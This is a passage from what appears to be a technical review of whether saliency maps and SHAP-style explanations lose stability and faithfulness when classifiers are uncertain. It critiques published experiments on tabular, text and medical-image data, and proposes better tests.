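Extending diffusion methods to uncertainty looks feasible. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, Ha and Bender (2025) adapted them to models that output a number instead of a class. Predictive entropy is also a number, so a developer could steer each step towards lower entropy. Computing time would be a larger obstacle. Zeid and Bender (2026) write in *SCE-LITE-HQ* that existing counterfactual methods already need substantial computation and often a generative model made for one dataset. They propose using general pretrained models instead. To lower epistemic uncertainty, the software would also have to run an ensemble of classifiers at every guided step. Sharper generated photographs could also make it easier for a viewer to mistake an invented tail for a real one.

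## Whether saliency maps become less reliable as uncertainty rises

Researchers who would withhold class maps for uncertain predictions assume that the maps get worse as uncertainty rises. Softmax gives no reason to expect this, since its gradient vanishes at high confidence and not near a tie. The claim therefore depends on experiments. Most of these measure either stability or faithfulness, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) compares eight ways of turning computer programs into images, and those that gave the most faithful Grad-CAM maps tended to give the least stable ones.

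### Stability on tabular data

The most extensive evidence comes from experiments Mikriukov and colleagues published in March 2026. They sorted samples of wine, beans and rice by a random forest's epistemic uncertainty, divided each dataset into three equal groups, and picked 50 samples from each group. They added a little noise to each sample and used Kendall's tau to measure how much the noise changed the SHAP ranking of the features. The rankings were most stable at low uncertainty, somewhat less stable at medium uncertainty, and far less stable at high uncertainty. The order was the same on all three datasets and at all three noise levels. This is fairly strong evidence because it compares individual predictions under the same amount of noise.

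They also tested what a viewer would gain if the software deferred the most uncertain samples. They made noisy copies of 500 samples at ten noise levels and counted an explanation as stable if its tau was at least 0.7. When they deferred the more uncertain half, 73.5% of the remaining explanations were stable for wine, 99.6% for beans and 100% for rice. Their precision and recall figures also imply how many of the deferred explanations were stable:

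| Share of explanations that were stable | Wine | Beans | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 64% | 81% | 88% |
| Less uncertain half (kept) | 73.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| More uncertain half (deferred) | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| Most uncertain tenth | 62% | 11% | 33% |

On beans and rice, most explanations for the most uncertain tenth of samples were unstable. But deferring the most uncertain half would withhold mostly stable explanations. On wine, explanations for the most uncertain tenth were about as stable as average. When Mikriukov and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions with LIME instead, deferring half the samples raised the average tau on beans and rice but slightly lowered it on wine, from 0.747 to 0.725.

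The table may also overstate the link between uncertainty and instability. Mikriukov and colleagues pooled the ten noise levels and measured uncertainty on the noisy copies. Deferring uncertain samples therefore tends to defer the noisiest ones, whose explanations have changed most.

Rankings can also be unstable just because the contributions are small. Suppose noise changes each SHAP value by up to 0.3. Contributions of 3, 2 and 1 keep their order, but contributions of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 may not. If uncertain predictions tend to have smaller contributions, their rankings will change more even with the same amount of noise. A viewer shouldn't rely on such a ranking, but could still learn from the values that no feature mattered much.

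*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares repeated SHAP runs on the same input and model, and groups the predictions by probability. Explanations generally varied more for probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 than for those above 0.9 or below 0.1. But the feature rankings for confident predictions also varied, sometimes as much as a randomised baseline. On one dataset, several types of model had rankings that varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. The paper attributes this to small gaps in importance between features next to each other in the ranking, which can occur at any confidence.

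### Removing the top-ranked features

Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that explanations of uncertain samples are less faithful as well as less stable. They took the 50 samples with the lowest uncertainty, the 50 with the highest and 50 at random. They replaced each sample's top one to five features, as ranked by SHAP, with typical values and measured the squared change in log-odds. The change was much larger for the low-uncertainty samples.

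This test favours confident predictions, which have more log-odds to lose. Consider a model whose log-odds are simply the sum of its features' contributions, so that a list of those contributions is a perfectly faithful explanation:

| Prediction | Contributions | Probability | Squared change without the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | +2, +1, +1 | 0.98 | 4 |
| Uncertain, little evidence | +0.2, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
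| Uncertain, conflicting evidence | +3, −2.6 | 0.60 | 9 |

The confident prediction scores 100 times as high as the one with little evidence, although both explanations are exact. The prediction with conflicting evidence scores even higher. So the small changes that Mikriukov and colleagues found may mean that the uncertain samples contained little evidence, rather than that SHAP picked the wrong features. To find out which, they could have tested whether removing the top-ranked features had a larger effect than removing randomly chosen ones from the same samples.

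In another test, they added columns of random numbers to the data, up to ten for each real feature, and retrained the models. SHAP assigned more of the importance to these columns when the prediction was uncertain. This may be an accurate description of the models, though they take it as a fault in the explanations. If a forest has learned to use random numbers to classify a wine, a faithful explanation has to include them, and a developer would want to know that the forest uses them.

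### Leaf images and noise

Mikriukov and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to classify images of tomato leaves as healthy or as having one of two diseases. They applied seven levels of noise, starting from none, to 100 test images. At each level, they averaged the epistemic uncertainty across the images, as well as the structural similarity between each image's clean and noisy saliency maps. Each increase in noise raised the average uncertainty and lowered the average similarity, so the rank correlation between the two was −1.0 for both Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

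This correlation compares seven noise levels, not 100 images. Noise makes a network less certain and also changes its maps, so the two averages can move together even if uncertain images have no worse maps than certain ones. An edge detector would probably get the same result, because its output also changes more as noise increases. Two invented images show how the averages can mislead:

| Noise | Uncertainty of A | Uncertainty of B | Map similarity for A | Map similarity for B |
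|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Moderate | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Strong | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The average uncertainty rises from 0.025 to 0.045 and the average similarity falls from 1.0 to 0.55, so the correlation across noise levels is −1.0. But image B is always more uncertain than the other image, and its map is more stable.

The only comparison between individual leaves uses a few examples from the two extremes of uncertainty. At the strongest noise, the maps for low-uncertainty leaves had similarities above 0.47, compared with about 0.3 for high-uncertainty leaves. The high-uncertainty maps also looked diffuse before any noise was added. These examples fit the claim but are too few to show how common the pattern is. Correlating uncertainty with similarity across the 100 images at one noise level would have tested the claim.

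A change of label could also explain part of the difference, if the software maps whichever class ranks first after the noise is added. This would not affect the SHAP results for wine and rice. Those datasets have only two classes, so the SHAP values for one class are those for the other with the signs reversed, and Mikriukov and colleagues ranked features by absolute value.

Evidence from medical images conflicts on whether uncertain predictions have more diffuse maps. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) links lower confidence to more diffuse Grad-CAM maps, but only from four example scans. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports the opposite for 1,000 images of organs. Its software outputs a set of possible labels, which is larger when the classifier is less certain,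 and larger sets went with more concentrated Grad-CAM maps (a rank correlation of −0.30 between set size and heatmap spread). Neither result measures faithfulness, since a map can be concentrated on the wrong place.

The main experiments by Mikriukov and colleagues all concern epistemic uncertainty, so an image that every model scores as a tie between classes belongs in the low-uncertainty group. The groups also differ in confidence, because when the models' average probability is 0.98, the variance of their probabilities can't exceed about 0.02. The experiments therefore can't show whether explanations deteriorate because the models disagree or because confidence is low, and they provide little evidence about images that are simply ambiguous.

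### When the models disagree

In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues compared explanations of certain and uncertain predictions about incomes, criminal reoffending and breast cancer. They trained ensembles of decision-tree models or neural networks, and counted a prediction as uncertain if its variance across the ensemble was unusually high for the dataset. The table shows their results on the income data for three of the five explanation methods they tested. Each pair gives the score for certain predictions first, then for uncertain ones.

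| Measure | Exact Shapley values | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between models | 0.07 / 0.39 | 20.0 / 46.5 | 20.4 / 20.0 |
| Complexity | 1.88 / 1.96 | 1.53 / 1.55 | 1.92 / 1.98 |
| Monotonicity | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | 0.00 / −0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / −0.02 |

Complexity measures how widely an explanation spreads importance over the features. Monotonicity measures how steadily the model's performance changes as the researchers add features in order of importance. Faithfulness is the correlation between a feature's importance and the change in the prediction when the researchers hide that feature.

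Only the variance differs much, and part of that difference follows from how Shapley values are defined. They add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, so if two models with similar baselines give different outputs, some of their Shapley values must differ. Each explanation may still be faithful to its own model. Shaikhina and colleagues also prove that the average of the models' Shapley values is exactly the explanation of their average prediction. The averaged prediction therefore has a single, well-defined explanation even when the models disagree.

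The faithfulness scores can't show a decline as uncertainty rises, because they are already about zero for low-uncertainty predictions. Even exact Shapley values score no better than chance on these predictions, which casts doubt on the measure. The differences in complexity are small, and a more complex map may be correct, since a close decision may depend on many features.

Shaikhina and colleagues strongly advise against using existing feature-importance methods on uncertain samples, then recommend showing the explanation's uncertainty instead of leaving the explanation out. Their results support the recommendation better than the warning, because their main finding is that explanations differ between models. Their evidence on images is an appendix of LIME and SHAP maps for ten uncertain handwritten digits, which they judged by eye.

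### Plausible explanations of uncertain text

Experiments on text provide some evidence against a general decline in reliability. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, used five language models to classify film reviews, tweets and hate speech. They measured plausibility, which is how well the words a saliency method ranked highest matched the words people had marked as important. The table gives the range of correlations between plausibility and uncertainty across the five models and four saliency methods.

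| Dataset | Texts marked by people | Predictive entropy | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62 | −0.21 to 0.12 | −0.37 to 0.04 |
| Tweets | 1,659 | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.25 |
| Hate speech | 1,142 | 0.26 to 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

On tweets and hate speech, explanations were more plausible when the model was less certain. When Marjanović and colleagues included copies of the texts with misspelled or masked words, the correlation between uncertainty and plausibility became negative on film reviews for every model and method, but stayed positive on tweets and hate speech. They suggest that models trained on messy text get better at finding the important words when the models are uncertain.

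The pattern could have other causes. With only 62 film reviews, chance could account for many of the negative correlations found before noise was added. The plausibility score also tends to be higher when people mark a larger share of the words, because even a random ranking would then match more of them. If the models were less certain about such texts, plausibility would rise with uncertainty even if the explanations were no better. The correlations also cover only correct predictions, which leaves out many of the uncertain cases that matter most to a viewer.

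Plausibility is also different from faithfulness. If a network recognises wolves by the snow around them, a faithful map marks the snow, but people who marked the muzzle would find a map of the muzzle more plausible. Marjanović and colleagues defend their measure by showing that accuracy generally fell most when they altered the words that people had marked. This suggests that the models use those words on average, but not that a model used them for a particular text it was uncertain about.

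### Unstable maps of confident predictions

If saliency maps are often unstable for confident predictions too, uncertainty may be a poor basis for choosing which maps to withhold. For *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 networks of the same design from different random weights. Each network correctly classified between 87% and 89% of validation photographs from ten ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they divided the strength of the average saliency map by the strength of the variation between networks, so a ratio below 1 means the variation is stronger than what the maps have in common.

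| Method | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 |
| Gradient of the logit | 0.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM at the last layer | 2.36 |

For gradient maps, they found no correlation between this ratio and prediction quality, judged from the softmax outputs. This is the most direct evidence on photographs that unstable maps also occur with confident predictions. But they don't report the size of the correlation, and the networks were so accurate on ten easy classes that few of their predictions may have been uncertain.

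This finding is compatible with the higher variance that Shaikhina and colleagues found for uncertain predictions. They selected samples on which the models disagreed about the probability, so the explanations had to differ somewhere. Woerl and colleagues explained logits and measured variation relative to the strength of the map. They stress that variation between networks doesn't prove the maps wrong. One network may recognise a dog by its ears and another by its coat, and both maps can be faithful. But a map from one network may give an incomplete picture of what identifies a dog.

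A network's design and training also affect how stable its saliency maps are. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares explanation methods on eight networks, using a score that is higher when maps are less stable. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. A handful of images accounted for most of the transformer's high average. Checking whether the transformer was uncertain about those images would be a simple test of whether uncertainty makes maps unstable.

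*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, makes maps more stable under noise. Averaging a map over noisy copies of the image also makes it more stable, but *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) shows that the smoothed map is less faithful to the original one.

### A cluster of maps with mostly wrong predictions

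Kierdorf and Roscher (2023), in *Reliability Scores from Saliency Map Clusters for Improved Image-based Harvest-Readiness Prediction*, tried using saliency maps to find wrong predictions. Their network predicted from a photograph whether a cauliflower plant would be ready to harvest within three days. They grouped the Grad-CAM maps for their validation images into eight clusters by similarity. One cluster contained over 70% of all the errors, and about 95% of its predictions were wrong. In each of the other clusters, no more than 30% were wrong.

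They then assigned each test image to the cluster with the most similar maps and found that 80% of the wrong test predictions fell in one cluster. Reversing every prediction in that cluster raised test accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%. The method did not work with occlusion maps, which show how the score changes when the software covers part of the image. Errors were spread over all the clusters of those maps.

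These results don't show that maps get worse as uncertainty rises, because Kierdorf and Roscher don't report the confidence of the predictions in each cluster. With two classes, a well-calibrated classifier that can't tell them apart should be wrong about half the time. An error rate of 95% would mean that the network used information that distinguishes the classes but systematically predicted the wrong one.

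The choice of class to map might also explain the result. The average map of the cluster showed no distinctive region, and Grad-CAM often gives a nearly blank map for the class that a two-class network did not choose. If the software mapped the correct label instead of the predicted one, misclassified images would tend to get blank maps for that reason alone. The method would then fail on new plants, because their correct labels are unknown. Kierdorf and Roscher write only that Grad-CAM explains "the class of interest", which could be either label, so anyone using the method should first check that it works with maps of the predicted class.

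### Tests on larger networks

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to sort images by confidence and compare the quality of their saliency maps, either for networks trained on all of ImageNet or for vision transformers. Tests usually average the scores over all images. For example, *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) evaluates maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, for a convolutional network and a transformer. It prints the confidence beside some example maps but doesn't break down the scores by confidence.

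Other tests leave out many uncertain cases. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) measures faithfulness only on correctly classified images, which usually removes a much larger share of low-confidence predictions than of high-confidence ones.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The experiment would have to separate the causes of low confidence. Dividing every logit by the same number can lower confidence without changing what the network has learned. With two classes, dividing by 10 turns a probability of 0.98 into 0.60, but a gradient map of the logit keeps the same pattern. Low confidence therefore can't by itself make a logit map unfaithful, and any decline in faithfulness must come from the image or from what the network has learned. *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) examines how such adjustments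 affect other kinds of map.

Researchers could run an ensemble of five networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and form three groups:

- predictions with high confidence
- predictions with low confidence on which the networks agree
- predictions with low confidence on which the networks disagree

Follow-up experiments would include wrong predictions and use the same mix of classes in each group. They would also repeat the test with a vision transformer and compare logit, probability and contrast maps separately.

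To measure stability, researchers would add the same amount of noise to every image, always map the class that ranked first for the original image, and compare images within each noise level. An edge detector would provide a baseline, because some images may give less stable maps with any method.

To measure faithfulness, they would take each image, cover many random sets of patches, and calculate the correlation between the total value the map assigns to the covered patches and the change in the output. Making every contribution ten times larger doesn't change a correlation, so confident predictions would have no advantage. All three predictions in the earlier table of contributions would score 1. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* already includes such a test, so a first version would only require sorting its results by confidence.

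The software's choice of replacement for the covered patches can affect the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tries nine replacements and finds that deletion scores depend too much on this choice to be reliable, for both a convolutional network and a transformer. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) finds that results also depend on the size of the patches and on whether the test follows the predicted or the correct class. The researchers would therefore need to check that the order of the three groups stays the same under several replacements and patch sizes.

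The researchers could also create images for which they know what the map should highlight. They could train a network on photographs in which a small coloured mark identifies the class, then gradually fade the mark in the test photographs. The network's confidence would fall as the mark fades, but a faithful map should still highlight the mark's location as long as the network uses it. To make the networks disagree, the researchers could train them on only a few marked photographs.

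If faithfulness were equal in all three groups, map quality would not be a reason to withhold any maps. If faithfulness fell only where the networks disagree, software could use epistemic uncertainty to decide which maps to withhold. If it fell for all low-confidence predictions, the software could use confidence instead, which requires only one network.

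## Whether maps of uncertainty are themselves reliable

Researchers who reject class maps for uncertain predictions need to show that uncertainty maps pass the same tests, because UA-Backprop and the covariance method both start from class maps. Wang and colleagues argue that class maps often fail on wrong, uncertain predictions. If so, their own method, UA-Backprop, may fail for the same reason.

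### Five properties and eight scores

Schiller and colleagues published the broadest test so far in March 2026. They took four properties from a published list of twelve that explanations should have, and added a fifth, conveyance, which is how reliably an increase in uncertainty shows up in the map.

| Property | Score | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Feature flipping: how the uncertainty changes as the software replaces the top-ranked features | Low |
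| Consistency | Repeatability: how similar the maps from repeated runs are | High |
| Continuity | Relative input stability: how much the map changes when the input changes slightly | Low |
| Compactness | Complexity: how widely the map spreads the uncertainty | Low |
| Conveyance | Relative rank improvement: whether a feature rises in the ranking after the researchers make it abnormal | High |
| Conveyance | Conveyance similarity: how well the map matches a theoretical approximation | High |

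Repeatability and conveyance similarity each have two versions, one using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of values, and one using rank correlation. This brings the total to eight scores.

Schiller and colleagues applied them to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, using many runs of one network rather than an ensemble. They ran the network with either Monte Carlo dropout or Monte Carlo dropconnect, which switches off random weights instead of units. They computed the class maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP, or the gradient multiplied by the input. They tested these combinations on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on wines described by 11 features, and included LIME for the wines. For each dataset, they trained the network five times on different parts of the data and scored 100 random test samples each time.

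### Maps that repeat themselves

To measure repeatability, Schiller and colleagues computed the map $u$ again $M$ times with different random numbers and averaged the similarity:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}(u, u^m).$$

On the wine data with dropout, SHAP had a cosine similarity of 0.96 but a rank correlation of only 0.005. This is possible because SHAP spread the uncertainty almost evenly over the features, with a complexity of 2.38 out of a maximum of 2.40 for 11 features. Two nearly even maps have a high cosine similarity even if their rankings are unrelated. SHAP also had the best stability score on these data, although its ranking was effectively random.

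On the digits, every combination had a rank correlation of 1.000 to three decimals and a cosine similarity of at least 0.975. Schiller and colleagues doubt that these scores are sensitive enough for images, and the black background could make them less sensitive. If the software stores black as 0, most of these methods give a black pixel a value of zero in every run. If 80% of the pixels were black, the rank correlation would be about 0.98 even if the order of the other 20% were completely random. A score near 1 therefore mainly reflects the unchanged background.

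### Replacing the top-ranked features

Feature flipping is the removal test for faithfulness, applied to uncertainty. The software replaces the top-ranked features one after another and tracks the variance $s^2$ of the predictions. For wines, it draws replacement values from the training data, and for digits it blurs the pixels. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Schiller and colleagues discuss relative changes, which suggests that they divide by the starting variance. The score is then roughly

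$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{s^2(x^{(k)})}{s^2(x)},$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the sample after $k$ replacements. A score below 1 means that the replacements lowered the uncertainty on average.

| | Dropout | Dropconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | 1.12 to 1.22 | 0.89 to 0.95 |
| Digits | 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

The choice of mapping method hardly matters, since each range covers all the methods tested. Dropout and dropconnect differ much more, but they produce different variances, and the variance from dropconnect may be easier to remove. The difference therefore doesn't show that dropconnect gives better maps.

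With dropout, replacing the features that supposedly caused the uncertainty about a wine raised the uncertainty on average. Bley and colleagues, who developed the covariance method, got a much better result on a wine dataset. Their score with dropout and layer-wise relevance propagation was 0.49, compared with 1.12 here, where lower is better. Their network was larger, and they tested the 100 most uncertain wines instead of random ones. Testing the most uncertain wines probably accounts for part of the gap, because an unusually high value tends to fall after almost any change. Replacing features in a random order for comparison would show how much of the fall is due to the map.

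Feature flipping can also give a map a good score when blurring the pixels it highlights destroys the evidence. Suppose two networks give "wolf" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, so the variance is 0.09. If the software blurs the whole animal, both networks might fall back on 0.5. The variance then drops to zero, a perfect result, but only because the networks can no longer see the animal they disagreed about. The entropy of their average prediction rises from 0.97 bits to 1 bit. Wang and colleagues limited their blurring to 5% of the pixels, but that is still 39 pixels in a 28-by-28 image of a digit, enough to erase part of a stroke. Recording the entropy and the top class alongside the variance would reveal such cases.

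The test can err in the other direction too. Schiller and colleagues point out that removing one source of uncertainty can add another, because the altered input may be unlike the network's training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends replacements that keep the image close to that data and, for vision transformers, making the network ignore the removed patches instead of painting over them.

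### Abnormal patches that fell in the ranking

For relative rank improvement, Schiller and colleagues made a feature abnormal on purpose and checked whether it moved up in the ranking of causes of uncertainty. If feature $i$ had rank $r_i$ before the change and $r_i'$ after it, the score is

$$\mathrm{RRI} = \frac{r_i - r_i'}{r_i}.$$

For wines, they set one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its mean. For digits, they inverted the colours of 25 random patches. The table gives the average scores with dropout, and the scores with dropconnect were similar.

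| | Wine | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.715 | −0.406 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.719 | −0.339 |
| Gradient times input | 0.719 | −0.326 |
| SHAP | −0.498 | −0.144 |
| LIME | −2.012 | not tested |

On digits, all eight combinations scored below zero, from −0.144 to −0.440. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the altered patches unexpectedly fell in the ranking, and ask whether the fault lies with the maps or the score.

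The formula makes a negative average likely even if most patches rise in rank. If two patches swap ranks 2 and 10, the one that rises scores 0.8 and the one that falls scores −4, so the average is −1.6. A map that ranked the features at random each time would average about −0.65 for 11 features and −2.6 for 784 pixels. The digit scores are negative but well above −2.6.

The wine scores are easier to interpret. Each wine has 11 features, and the researchers altered each one in turn, so the highest possible average is 0.725 and the lowest is −2.02. The three gradient-based methods almost always ranked the altered feature first, and LIME almost always ranked it last. SHAP's ranking was close to random.

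The way the researchers altered the inputs may explain why the same methods did so well on wine and so badly on digits. For an ensemble of simple linear models, Bley and colleagues show that the contribution of feature $i$ on its own is

$$C_{ii} = x_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, which differs between models. Moving a standardised wine feature from 1 to 4 multiplies its contribution by 16. Inverting a white pixel to black changes $x_i$ from 1 to 0, so its contribution disappears. In these models, the change to the wine really adds to the variance, and the change to the white pixel really removes some.

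Suppose a digit has ten patches. Two lie on the white stroke and have ranks 1 and 2, and the other eight are black background. We invert one patch at a time. An inverted stroke patch turns black and drops to rank 10, while an inverted background patch turns white and rises to rank 1. Eight of the ten patches rise to the top when inverted, as the test requires, but the average score is −0.64.

The test also assumes that an inverted patch makes the network less certain, but a white square in an empty corner may not affect the prediction. Schiller and colleagues report how the ranks changed, but not whether the variance rose. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their patch experiment by keeping only the images whose uncertainty rose most.

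If someone erases part of a stroke, the network may well become uncertain, but the maps can't assign any of that uncertainty to the black pixels in the gap, because their value is zero. The transformation that Bley and colleagues used for electricity prices might let a map mark the gap. It gives the network several versions of each value, such as $1 - x$ and $1 + x$, so that they are never all zero, but using it would require retraining the network.

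### Scores that don't agree

Schiller and colleagues also checked whether the scores are consistent. The "between methods" column shows whether two mapping methods score well on the same samples. The "between samples" column shows whether two samples rank the methods in the same order. Both columns give rank correlations, first for wine and then for digits.

| Score | Between methods | Between samples |
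|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | 0.82 / 0.04 | 0.85 / 0.26 |
| Relative input stability | 0.07 / 0.40 | 0.14 / 0.28 |
| Complexity | 0.28 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.55 |
| Relative rank improvement | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.62 / 0.03 |
| Conveyance similarity (ranks) | 0.06 / 0.41 | 0.86 / 0.85 |

For anyone choosing a method, low agreement between samples is more serious than low agreement between methods, which needn't be a fault, since different methods may succeed on different images. On digits, ranking the methods by relative rank improvement gives an almost unrelated order from one image to the next, so the gap between −0.144 and −0.440 is a poor reason to prefer SHAP.

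Conveyance similarity does rank the methods consistently, but it measures something narrower. It compares the map with an estimate of how dropout should make the class map vary. For pixel $i$, the estimate is

$$p(1-p)\sum_j a_j^2\left(\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial a_j}\right)^2,$$

where $e_i$ is the pixel's class-map value, $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $p$ is the share of units switched off. The estimate treats the class map as a linear function of the activations. For the gradient times the input on digits, the cosine similarity was 0.08 with dropout and 0.99 with dropconnect. But Schiller and colleagues applied dropconnect only to the last layer, for lack of computing power. The logits are linear in the weights of that layer, so a linear estimate should fit well there whether or not the map is useful.

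The two conveyance measures were almost uncorrelated on both datasets (correlations between −0.11 and 0.09 on wine). Schiller and colleagues infer that the measures capture different aspects of conveyance. A simpler explanation for the gradient-based methods on wine is that their rank improvement is close to its maximum for nearly every sample, so it varies too little to correlate with anything. On digits, the rank score varies so much between images that noise could hide a real correlation.

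### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

An uncertainty map can mislead even if it divides the uncertainty score perfectly across the image, because the score itself may be wrong. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, trained networks on retinal scans and then tested them on scans of diseases absent from the training data. The table gives the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

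| Estimate | Unseen retinal diseases | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.386 | 0.826 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.392 | 0.844 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.497 | 0.900 |

All three uncertainty estimates usually distinguish chest X-rays from retinal scans. But entropy and dropout tended to give lower uncertainty for unseen diseases than for familiar ones. A map of that uncertainty would show a doctor how a misleadingly low value was distributed over the scan. This failure depends on the data. Dropout scored 0.880 when the network had learned to classify blood cells and the unfamiliar images were bone marrow cells.

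Developers can check some properties of an estimate before they map it. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposed a test called epistemic calibration for classifiers with two classes. Take all the images for which an ensemble gives the same set of predictions, and let $q$ be the share of them that belong to the class. If $p_h$ is the prediction of model $h$, $\bar p$ is the average and $\mathrm{Var}(p_h)$ is the epistemic uncertainty, then averaging over the models gives

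$$\overline{(q - p_h)^2} = (q - \bar p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p_h).$$

The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if the left side, the average squared error of the networks' probabilities, equals their variance. In the earlier example, the networks gave "wolf" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, with an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09. If 60% of such images show wolves, the average squared error is also 0.09. If 80% do, the error is 0.13, so the reported uncertainty of 0.09 is too small.

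Few images have exactly the same predictions, so Hoarau groups images with similar predictions and averages the gap between the two sides across groups, weighting each group by its size. On small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the gap was about 0.04 for random forests and 0.01 or less for dropout, dropconnect and deep ensembles. The larger gap for random forests is a reason for caution about the experiments that used a random forest's variance to sort explanations by uncertainty.

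The good scores for dropout are weaker evidence than they look. Hoarau split the ten classes into yes-or-no tasks such as "cat" or "not cat". The dropout networks were right 88% to 92% of the time, but a model that gave every photograph a probability of 0.1 would be right 90% of the time and perfectly calibrated. The networks were also small and worked on compressed versions of the photographs. And if the average prediction were wrong by 10 percentage points everywhere, the gap would be 0.01, because it is a squared error.

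The test also requires little, because the two sides of the equation match whenever the average prediction is right, whatever the variance. Five identical, well-calibrated networks would pass with an epistemic uncertainty of zero for every image, including images unlike anything in their training data. Hoarau proves a related result: in an epistemically calibrated ensemble, the variance carries no information about the correct label beyond what the average already gives. Developers may still be able to use the variance to decide where to collect more data, but passing the test doesn't establish that.

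Heiss and colleagues go further and adjust the estimate, calibrating the aleatoric and epistemic parts of an ensemble's uncertainty separately. A developer who does this must compute the uncertainty map from the adjusted predictions. Otherwise, the map's values will add up to the original uncertainty estimate instead of the adjusted one shown to the viewer.

### Medical images and few independent comparisons

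Wang, Duell and colleagues propose a different estimate, egRUE, which is easy to divide among pixels. They train a second network to reconstruct the image from the classifier's internal features, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of uncertainty. If $\hat x_j$ is the reconstruction of pixel $j$ and $\omega_j$ is the pixel's share of importance for the prediction, the uncertainty is

$$\sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat x_j|.$$

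Each term is one pixel's value on the map, so the pixel values add up to the estimate by definition. The estimate also scored 0.977 on the unseen retinal diseases, better than the alternatives.

The test of the maps themselves is less convincing. On blood cells, the researchers removed 10% to 90% of the pixels, starting with those the map marked as most uncertain, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Their method scored 0.148, and versions with other ways of computing importance scored 0.133 to 0.144. They count a larger area as better, because removing the sources of uncertainty should leave the network accurate. But a map that marked only empty background would also do well on this test. The scores are also very low. Depending on how the researchers scaled the area, 0.148 is an average accuracy of 15% or 19%, while always naming the most common cell type would be right about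 19.5% of the time. With so many pixels removed, the network may have been close to guessing whichever version was used.

Some tests instead check whether the map highlights a region that should be causing the uncertainty, such as a hat when the training photographs had none. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against treating success on such tests as proof of faithfulness. In its set of brain scans, a network can identify the tumour type without using the tumour region, so a map that covers the tumour may look right and still be unfaithful. The paper recommends reporting localization and faithfulness separately.

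Independent comparisons are rare, and the existing ones conflict. In the blurring test that Perez and colleagues ran on MNIST digits, Integrated Gradients did much better than CLUE, but in the UA-Backprop team's test, CLUE did better. The first test measured total entropy, while the second measured epistemic uncertainty on only the most uncertain images. The two teams also limited the blurring in different ways. Each team was testing a method of its own, and a developer can't determine from either result which of the two older methods to use.

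Schiller and colleagues did not develop the covariance method, but it is the only method they tested, and they used two simple datasets and small networks. They present the results as an illustration of their scores, not as general conclusions. Jeong and colleagues included larger photographs in their experiment, but used the images that the network was most sure about. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to compare uncertainty maps from several research teams on uncertain, full-size natural photographs.

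## Whether these explanations help people judge a prediction

A faithful saliency map can still lead a viewer to trust a wrong label. Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.3, just ahead of several similar animals, and the map for "wolf" highlights the muzzle. After rescaling, the map is as bright as one for a confident prediction, so the highlighted muzzle looks like a good reason to believe the label.

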